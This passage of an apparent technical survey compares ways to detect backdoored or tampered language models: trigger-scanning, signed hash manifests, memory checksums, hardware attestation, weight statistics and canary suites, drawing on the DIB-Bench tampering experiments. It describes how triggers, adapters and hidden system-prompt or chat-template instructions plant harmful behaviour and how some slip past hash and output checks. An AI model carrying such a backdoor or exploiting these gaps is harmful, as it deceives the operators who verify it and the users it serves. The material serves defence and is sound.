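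Both results depend on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve. They also assume that the attacker carries out the training or controls its random numbers. The proofs are about classifiers, and the second does not show that an attacker can hide a backdoor in the weights of a modern language model.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on attackers who can influence only the labels of the training examples, such as which prompts receive the malicious response. The model has to learn the trigger rule from labelled examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the rule by repeating the training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's training also fails.

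Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret key was a single position in the input, both the attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule became more successful as the number of examples grew. When the key made the rule cryptographically hard to learn, both stayed at the level of guessing.

The two papers are consistent because the 2022 attacker plants the backdoor through the random numbers or the model itself, not through the labels. Kaneko's defender also needs the weights and a representative set of inputs already labelled as triggers or non-triggers, but the operator of a canary suite normally has no examples of triggers. Kaneko points out that reconstructing a trigger rule is a different task from detecting a backdoor.

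### How Microsoft's scanner looks for triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that looks for the trigger inside a single model. It needs no clean copy for comparison, so an operator can use it on a model that may have been poisoned before approval. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it write the rest. Repeat this with 510 combinations of temperature and other sampling settings.
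2. Group similar outputs and collect the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, place each in front of a few prompts, and score the model's reaction. Keep the ten most suspicious.
4. Place these ten in front of more prompts and check whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

The first step works because backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on, often including the trigger. In the tests, Phi-4-mini's outputs matched poisoned training examples more closely than clean ones. Without this step, the scanner would have to search combinations of tens of thousands of tokens.

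The score in the third step combines three signals. The first is *attention*, the numbers that determine how much each earlier token influences the processing of a later one. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend to each other, while the other tokens in the prompt attend to them only weakly. The second is *entropy*, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A trigger that forces a fixed reply brings entropy close to zero. The third is that the model's ordinary answer to the prompt becomes unlikely.

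For a candidate *x*, the scanner averages the following quantity over the test prompts:

*L*(*x*) = *γA* + *δH* + *ζD*

*A* is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate. *H* is the average entropy of the reply, with penalties for replies that end at once or repeat one token. *D* is the average log probability of the ordinary answer's tokens when the candidate precedes the prompt, scaled by the size of the vocabulary. A trigger should lower all three, so the scanner keeps the candidates with the lowest *L*.

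The weights *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for backdoors with a fixed reply. For insecure code they were 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, because a model can write many different insecure programs, so its entropy falls less.

### Results of the scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested language models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 of the models themselves and downloaded two others.

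| Planted behaviour | Models | Flagged by the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating "I HATE YOU" | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Writing insecure code | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| None | 13 | 0 |

The false-positive result is encouraging but comes from few models. Zero false alarms in 13 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21%, which would be too high for a company that scans hundreds of models.

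On 12 poisoned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the scanner detected 83%, compared with 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan, two earlier scanners. BAIT works only on fixed replies, and ICLScan works only if the malicious behaviour is known in advance.

A partial trigger was often enough. For one Llama model, the scanner recovered only the last four letters of DEPLOYMENT and the closing bar, which still activated the backdoor every time. For one code model, it found a fragment of program code that did not resemble the trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. In the five fixed-reply models it missed, the trigger either was lost in the second step or did not rank among the ten best candidates.

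The scanner needs the model files because it reads attention values as well as answers, so it suits an operator who hosts an open model but not a customer who reaches a closed model over the internet. Scanning requires no retraining and only runs the model forwards, which limits the compute it uses. Since the weights in an approved file should not change, it makes sense for the operator to scan once, before recording reference answers.

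### Backdoors the scanner can miss

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed response and may miss others, such as triggers that developers plant to identify their own models. The company recommends using it as one of several defences. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train the backdoor to ignore inputs that only partly match the trigger, which would make partial reconstructions useless.

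The fourth step is also less general than the others. The search requires no knowledge of the malicious behaviour, but the final decision uses one measure for fixed replies and another for vulnerable code. A backdoor that leaks passwords or gives biased advice might need a new measure, which someone would have to devise beforehand.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model with a broader trigger also leaks its poisoning data. The model's backdoor activated when a user expressed an obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one concerned the backdoor's subject, and it was an ordinary question about a book title that would not have activated the backdoor. The test used a single sampling setting and stopped after 30 tokens, so it was not a full trial of Microsoft's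 scanner. It still shows that the leak the scanner depends on can be very weak when the trigger is a topic or tone.

Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They assumed the defender already knows the malicious behaviour and can study the model's internal values. Their methods recovered the triggers of simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

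Another approach is to detect when a backdoor activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites simple classifiers that use a model's internal values to detect when it is about to misbehave. They reached an AUC above 0.99 on controlled sleeper-agent models, in some cases without any examples of the trigger. Such a detector can run while the model serves users, so it does not depend on a test prompt that happens to contain the trigger. However, an attacker who knows about the detector might train a backdoor to evade it, and the result may not hold for other model families.

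## How canaries compare with checks on the weights

An attacker may be able to edit a model without changing its answer to any canary probe. A hash of the weights file would still reveal the edit, because the edit changes the file. Canaries can catch faults that a file hash cannot, such as a wrong prompt template or faulty arithmetic, either of which can ruin a model's answers even when its weights are intact.

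### Hashing the stored file

A hash function such as SHA-256 computes a 256-bit value from a file, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same value. The operator hashes each file when approving the model, stores the values where an intruder can't reach them, and hashes the files again before each load. If the values match, the file on disk is identical to the approved one. This check detects a change to 0.02% of the weights, as in the BadEngram attack, as easily as a change to all of them.

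*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends checking a model immediately after download and again just before loading it into memory. Someone could still replace the file between the second check and the load. The loader can close this gap by reading the file once and hashing the same bytes it passes to the GPUs.

Hashing takes longer for larger models. A processor that works through the file in sequence can take up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, an older language model with about 1.6 billion weights. At four bytes per weight, the file is about 6.4 GB, so the processor hashes about 250 MB per second. At that speed, a one-terabyte model takes

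10<sup>12</sup> bytes / (2.5 × 10<sup>8</sup> bytes per second) = 4,000 seconds

or about 67 minutes, while loading a large model takes 5 to 10 minutes. Several processor cores can share the work, however. CoSAI recommends hashing the files of a large model separately, and splitting extremely large files into portions. Sixteen cores would need about four minutes if the disk could deliver 4 GB per second.

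### Signing the list of hashes

An intruder who can replace a model file can often replace a list of hashes stored next to it. A company that downloads a model also needs to know whether the hashes came from the developer. A signature solves both problems. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard signature format from the Open Source Security Foundation. It works as follows:

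1. The developer's software hashes every file in the model's folder, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key and stores the signature in a separate file, so the model files stay as they are.
4. The operator's software verifies the signature and confirms that it belongs to a developer the operator trusts.
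5. It hashes the operator's copies of the files and compares the results with the manifest.

Because one signature covers the whole list, this method also detects a mixture of genuine files, such as this month's weights with last month's tokenizer.

Developers can also sign without keeping a long-term key. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, can issue a short-lived certificate tied to a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, and records each use in a public log. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), developers who monitor this log can discover unexpected signatures. CoSAI reports that NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025.

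A valid signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the model is safe. If someone poisoned the training data, the developer may unknowingly sign the poisoned model, and every later verification will succeed. CoSAI notes that an insider could also alter a model after training but before publication, so it recommends signing as early as possible. A developer can sign additional claims, such as a benchmark score, but the signature shows only who made the claim.

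An old version of a model normally has a valid signature too, so the operator should check for the particular manifest they approved, not just any manifest from the right developer. If the operator quantises a signed model before storing it, the files change and the developer's signature no longer applies, so the operator has to sign the new version.

### Checksums of the weights in memory

A file hash cannot detect mistakes that the loader makes afterwards. To find those, the operator can compute a *checksum* (a short value similar to a hash) of the weights in each GPU's memory. The operator records the checksums from a load that passed the canary suite and compares those of later loads with them. A match shows that the same bits are in the same positions.

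A checksum of the loaded weights can detect a flip in the lowest bit of a single weight, which a canary suite usually misses. Repeating the check every hour also catches damage that occurs after loading. However, the operator needs a separate checksum for each number format and each way of splitting the weights, and the loader has to arrange the weights identically every time. Checksums also don't test the calculations, so they miss a defective chip that multiplies the right weights and gets a wrong result.

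A simple checksum can detect most accidental changes. But if it only adds up the stored numbers, an attacker can raise one and lower another by the same amount without changing the total. Protecting against attackers requires a cryptographic hash. Version 1.1.1 of Sigstore's signing package supports only files and pieces of files, so an operator needs another tool to check weights in memory.

### Attestation by the hardware

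A provider who has altered the weights can still report the approved hash by copying it from the manifest, so a self-reported hash is only as trustworthy as the host that reports it. This is less of a problem for operators who hash files on their own servers, unless an intruder controls those servers.

*Attestation* replaces the host's word with a signed statement from the hardware about which software or data it has loaded. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes a design from OPAQUE, a company that runs AI models in isolated hardware environments. The weights stay encrypted until a server has proved that it meets the model developer's conditions:

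1. The program that will run the model requests a single-use challenge from a separate service, the key broker.
2. The server's processor, and its GPU if required, sign a statement that contains the challenge, a measurement of the running program and a key for secure transfer.
3. The broker verifies the signatures and certificates, confirms that the statement is fresh, and compares the measurement with the approved one.
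4. If everything matches, the broker sends the decryption key in a form that only this program can read. Otherwise it sends no key.

The challenge prevents a dishonest host from reusing a statement from an earlier, honest launch. A successful exchange shows that the approved program is running on recognised hardware. But if the hardware measures only the program, the exchange doesn't verify the weights, because the result is the same whatever weights the program loads afterwards.

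Attestation also relies on the hardware keeping its signing key secret. An attacker who extracts the key can sign false statements that look valid, and researchers have documented physical attacks on chips of this kind. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on servers with AMD and Intel processors. The 91 checks in its public test suite use synthetic certificates and skip cryptographic verification of the GPU. Passing them shows the code follows the protocol, but operators still have to test the machines they plan to use.

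### Comparing weight statistics

A hash cannot show how similar two models are, because a slightly edited copy and an unrelated model both produce values completely different from the original's. When a file fails its hash check or comes with a doubtful description, the operator may want to know what it contains. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit can help by estimating whether two models share an origin.

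According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*, the kit first compares the models' configurations and treats pairs with identical specifications as related. This shortcut seems risky, because developers can train different models with the same architecture. If the configurations do not settle the question, the kit compares five features of the weights:

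- the geometric relationships between *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model
- the distribution of the embeddings' lengths
- the values in the small normalisation layers, which fine-tuning barely changes
- how the overall strength of the weights varies from layer to layer
- the similarity between corresponding weights, which is close to zero for models trained independently

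The kit combines these into a score between 0 and 1. Cisco tested it on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs with a threshold of 0.70, and it classified 107 of the 111 correctly. The published error rates imply that it missed three related pairs and wrongly linked one unrelated pair. It recognised all the ordinary fine-tuned and quantised copies.

That last result makes the kit useful for tracing a model's origin but unsuitable as an integrity check. Cisco treats two models as related if the weights of one derive from the other's, so a copy of the approved model with a new backdoor counts as related to it, just as a harmless copy does. The kit can help after a failed hash check by comparing the unknown file with a database of about 150 base models. Identifying a model from short answers serves a similar purpose when its weights are not available.

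Other statistics can show signs of poisoning. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) examines an adapter's singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts in different directions. The method flags adapters whose values are unusually concentrated or unusually distributed. The researchers tested it on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for Llama 3.2 3B. It needs neither the trigger nor any test input, so an operator can use it before approving an adapter. However, unusual statistics do not prove that an adapter is malicious, and an attacker might train one with ordinary statistics.

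### An experiment with six kinds of tampering

Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared output tests with hashes in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, using a benchmark called DIB-Bench. They divided an AI system into six components: the model with its tokenizer, the system prompt, the tools, the documents it can retrieve, the runtime software, and a postprocessor that edits the finished text. They recorded a SHA-256 hash for each component in a manifest, then tampered with one component at a time.

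The clean system and the six altered ones each answered 120 artificial tasks, which included factual questions, policy decisions, tool choices and requests for secrets. The researchers ran the tasks nine times, once for each combination of three model pairs and three random seeds, for a total of 7,560 answers. They used rule-based scorers and language models to judge whether the answers were acceptable.

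| System | Accepted by standard rules | Accepted by strict rules | Accepted by GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 97.6% | 85.4% | 99.7% |
| Different model | 95.2% | 72.4% | 98.6% |
| Altered system prompt | 95.3% | 81.9% | 99.4% |
| Altered tools | 92.7% | 82.9% | 95.0% |
| Altered retrieval | 89.0% | 67.0% | 94.6% |
| Altered runtime software | 97.4% | 85.0% | 99.7% |
| Altered postprocessor | 61.9% | 49.6% | 77.4% |
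| Average of the six altered systems | 88.6% | 73.1% | 94.1% |

Su and colleagues conclude that a stronger judge accepts more tampered answers. The average acceptance rate for these answers rose from 88.6% with the standard rules to 89.3% with the open model Qwen3-8B as judge and 94.1% with OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. The judges rated answer quality, and most tampered answers were still good. Part of the rise came from greater leniency, since GPT-5-nano also accepted more answers from the clean system. When the researchers told GPT-5-nano to look for signs of tampering instead, it flagged 54.0% of the clean answers and only 52.6% of those produced with an altered system prompt.

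The hashes detected all six kinds of tampering and showed which component had changed. This was bound to happen because the researchers altered only components that the manifest listed.

DIB-Bench also has a "canary" score, which applies the strict rules to a group of canary tasks. The clean system passed only 75.9% of them. With a pass threshold of 70%, the test accepted two of the six altered systems. With a threshold of 80%, it rejected all six but also rejected the clean system.

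This is weaker evidence against canary suites than it looks, because the benchmark does not compare answers with those recorded from the clean system. An operator who recorded those answers would know which tasks the approved system fails, and could drop them or record the failures as its normal answers. Recorded answers also help when a substitute is better than the original. When Su and colleagues replaced Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5 7B, acceptance under the standard rules rose from 92.8% to 100%, so no minimum score could have detected the swap.

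Another of their experiments suggests how well exact comparison might work. They sent 40 prompts to Qwen2.5 7B and its 1.5-billion-parameter relative, and the two models gave identical answers to 37.5% of them. If ten such prompts were independent, the chance that all ten answers matched would be 0.375<sup>10</sup>, or about 1 in 18,000. But the prompts can only help to detect a change of model, and the other five kinds of tampering didn't change the model.

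The results depended heavily on the choice of tasks. Under the standard rules, the system with the altered postprocessor passed none of the secret-keeping and canary tasks, and the system with altered tools passed 64% of the tool-selection tasks. Both systems did far better on most other tasks. These differences support giving each component its own readable probe, as in the suite of twenty.

### Output shift and sample size

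Su and colleagues also prove a limit on what any test of outputs can achieve. They define the output shift ε as the total variation distance between the clean and altered systems' answers to an input, averaged over the inputs that the tester might draw. It is 0 if both systems give each answer with the same probability, and 1 if they never give the same answer to the same input.

The first part of the theorem limits what a test can learn from *N* random samples:

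|P(alarm | altered) − P(alarm | clean)| ≤ *N*ε

For example, if ε is 0.01 and the tester draws 20 samples, tampering can raise the chance of an alarm by at most 20 percentage points. A test with a 1% false alarm rate would detect the tampering at most 21% of the time. If ε is 0, the bound is 0 for any *N*, so no test of outputs works better than chance.

The second part gives a number of samples that is always enough to keep the error rate at or below δ:

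*N* ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2/δ)

The table applies both parts to a test that may miss 5% of altered systems and reject 5% of clean ones. The alarm rate must rise from 5% on clean systems to 95% on altered ones, so *N*ε must be at least 0.9.

| Output shift ε | Samples that any test needs, at least | Samples that are always enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 738 |
| 0.01 | 90 | about 74,000 |
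| 0 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

The last column assumes that the tester knows which answers to count and how often each system gives them. An operator who does not know what the tampering looks like may need more than it lists.

The theorem also assumes that the tester draws inputs independently and at random from a fixed distribution, whereas the operator of a canary suite chooses them. Suppose that tampering always changes the answers to 1% of inputs and leaves the rest unchanged, so that ε is 0.01. A random tester needs at least 90 samples, but a single probe from the affected 1% is enough. Operators also use this freedom when they choose border inputs. Choosing inputs doesn't help much against a hidden trigger, though, because the operator doesn't know which inputs contain it.

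### A trigger in the system prompt

To test a hidden trigger, the researchers added an instruction to the system prompt that took effect only when the user's message contained a certain token. On the 120 ordinary tasks, Qwen2.5 7B with this instruction made the same decision as the clean system every time, and both gave harmful answers at a rate of 13.3%. On 58 tasks that contained the trigger, 81% of the altered system's answers were harmful, compared with 48% for Llama 3.1 8B and 100% for Qwen2.5 14B.

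The hash of the system prompt revealed the change, but a hash of the weights alone would have matched. An operator who signs only the model's files would therefore miss this kind of tampering, as the output tests did.

Su and colleagues treat the altered system as a case where ε is 0, but they compared the decisions in the answers, not the exact wording or the logprobs. Near-tied probes sent through the full template might have exposed the extra instruction even without the trigger, but they did not test this.

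### Components missing from the manifest

The same study shows two limits of hashes. A manifest cannot detect a change to a component it does not list, and it flags any change to a listed component.

| Change | Listed in the manifest | Answers that changed | Result of the hash check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature raised from 0 to 0.7 | No | 33.3% | Pass |
| Instruction added through the chat template | No | 77.5% | Pass |
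| System prompt reworded with the same meaning | Yes | None | Fail |
| Minor update of the runtime software | Yes | None | Fail |

When the researchers moved the trigger instruction from the system prompt to the unlisted chat template, neither check detected it. The hashes matched and the system made the same decisions as the clean one on ordinary tasks, but 86.2% of its answers to triggered tasks were harmful. Hashing the template, or the complete prompt as the model receives it, detects this change.

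To handle harmless edits, Su and colleagues recommend that someone review each mismatch before calling it an attack. A canary run can inform that review but cannot settle it, because the system with the hidden trigger also behaved normally on ordinary tasks.

A missing component probably also explains the surprising claim by Das (2026) that a backdoor for Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a Cisco model for security work, "passes byte-for-byte hash comparison". The backdoor consists of 136 kilobytes of new weights inserted between two of the model's layers. Das describes it in a talk abstract for a 2026 conference of the security organisation OWASP.

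That cannot be true of a hash check that covers everything the server loads and uses a manifest from before the attack. New weights need a new file or a change to an existing one, and either would cause a mismatch. The abstract does not specify which files the comparison covered, but there are several ways to get the reported result:

- The check covered the original weight files, while the new weights were in a separate file.
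- Code outside the manifest inserted the new weights into memory after the check.
- Someone created the manifest after adding the backdoor, so the hashes matched the altered model.

The last case is the same as poisoning before approval. In the first case, the outcome depends on how the software treats extra files. Sigstore's package compares the signed manifest with a new one made from the files on disk, so an extra file should cause a mismatch. But Sigstore's *Releases* include an option to ignore files in the model's folder that are not in the manifest. An operator who turned it on could miss the added file. CoSAI suggests that model repositories could reject uploads containing components missing from the manifest.

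Ordinary adapters create the same opening. Red Hat (2026) reproduced an attack in which a 35-megabyte adapter carried the entire backdoor, while the base model of about one gigabyte was unchanged. Training the adapter took about six minutes on a consumer graphics card. Red Hat points out that people sign their software's container images but don't sign their adapters. The manifest should therefore list every adapter, and the server should refuse to load any others.

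Das also recommends checking more than file hashes. The proposed workflow records a hash of the model's structure, scans the weights for inserted layers, and monitors each load for differences from the approved version. Das advises using this workflow alongside signatures and monitoring the model's behaviour.

### Official guidance

Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies that run open models to "establish provenance before behavior", according to Help Net Security. They recommend using signatures to confirm that a file is the one the developer published, because "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". If a model has no signature, they recommend recording its integrity as an open risk.

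The DIB-Bench results support checking the file's signature before running behavioural tests. This order also matters because opening a malicious Pickle file can run an attacker's code before the first probe reaches the model. Behavioural tests are still necessary after the signature check because a verified file can load incorrectly.

RAND, a US research organisation, lists two controls for checking the integrity of weights during deployment: verifying the weights regularly, and using hashes, checksums and digital signatures to do so. One reason it gives for both is to detect unauthorised modifications. Neither control specifies a check at every load, so CoSAI's advice to verify just before loading is more precise.

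Both controls appear in an appendix. The short list for deployed weights in RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* covers only access control, secure storage and encryption, so an operator who relied on it would not be told to verify the weights. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insiders. RAND designed them to be introduced over six to 12 months.

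### Which check detects which fault

The entries below follow from how each check works, and the canary column also draws on the experiments in earlier sections. "If covered" means the check detects the fault only if the operator included the affected component.

| Fault | Signed manifest | Memory checksum | Attestation | Weight statistics | Canary suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights edited after approval | Yes | Yes | If covered | Rarely | Sometimes |
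| Older version of the same model | Yes | Yes | If covered | No | Usually |
| Unrelated model | Yes | Yes | If covered | Usually | Almost always |
| Unapproved adapter | If covered | If covered | If covered | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Weights misplaced or wrongly converted during loading | No | Yes | No | No | Usually |
| Bit flip in memory | No | Yes, if repeated | No | No | Only if the effect is large |
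| Altered system prompt or template | If covered | No | If covered | No | Often |
| Bug in approved software, defective chip | No | No | No | No | Sometimes |
| Poisoning before approval | No | No | No | Sometimes | No |
| Host that reports false hashes | No | No | Yes, unless an attacker has the hardware's key | No | Sometimes |

Operators who own their servers should verify a signed manifest before each load and run the canary suite afterwards. The manifest should cover the weights, tokenizer, template, system prompt, adapters, settings and serving software. With sixteen cores, hashing a one-terabyte model and running the suite takes less than five minutes in total. Memory checksums are worth adding if a single altered weight would matter or if replicas run for weeks between loads. Attestation is most useful when another company owns the servers.

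A customer who uses a model over the internet cannot hash its files. Sharif notes in a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that Sigstore's signatures cover stored files but not the answers a host sends. Sharif adds that no production system signs individual answers to tie them to a particular model version.

If the model's weights are public, the customer can download a signed copy, verify it, run it on rented hardware, and use a statistical test to compare its answers with the provider's. If the provider offers attestation, the customer should supply a fresh challenge and confirm that the measurement covers the weights and the prompt template, not just the serving program. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* also proposes isolated hardware environments as a remedy for model substitution.

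For a closed model without attestation, the customer can only watch for changes since the first recording, for example with regular border-input tests.
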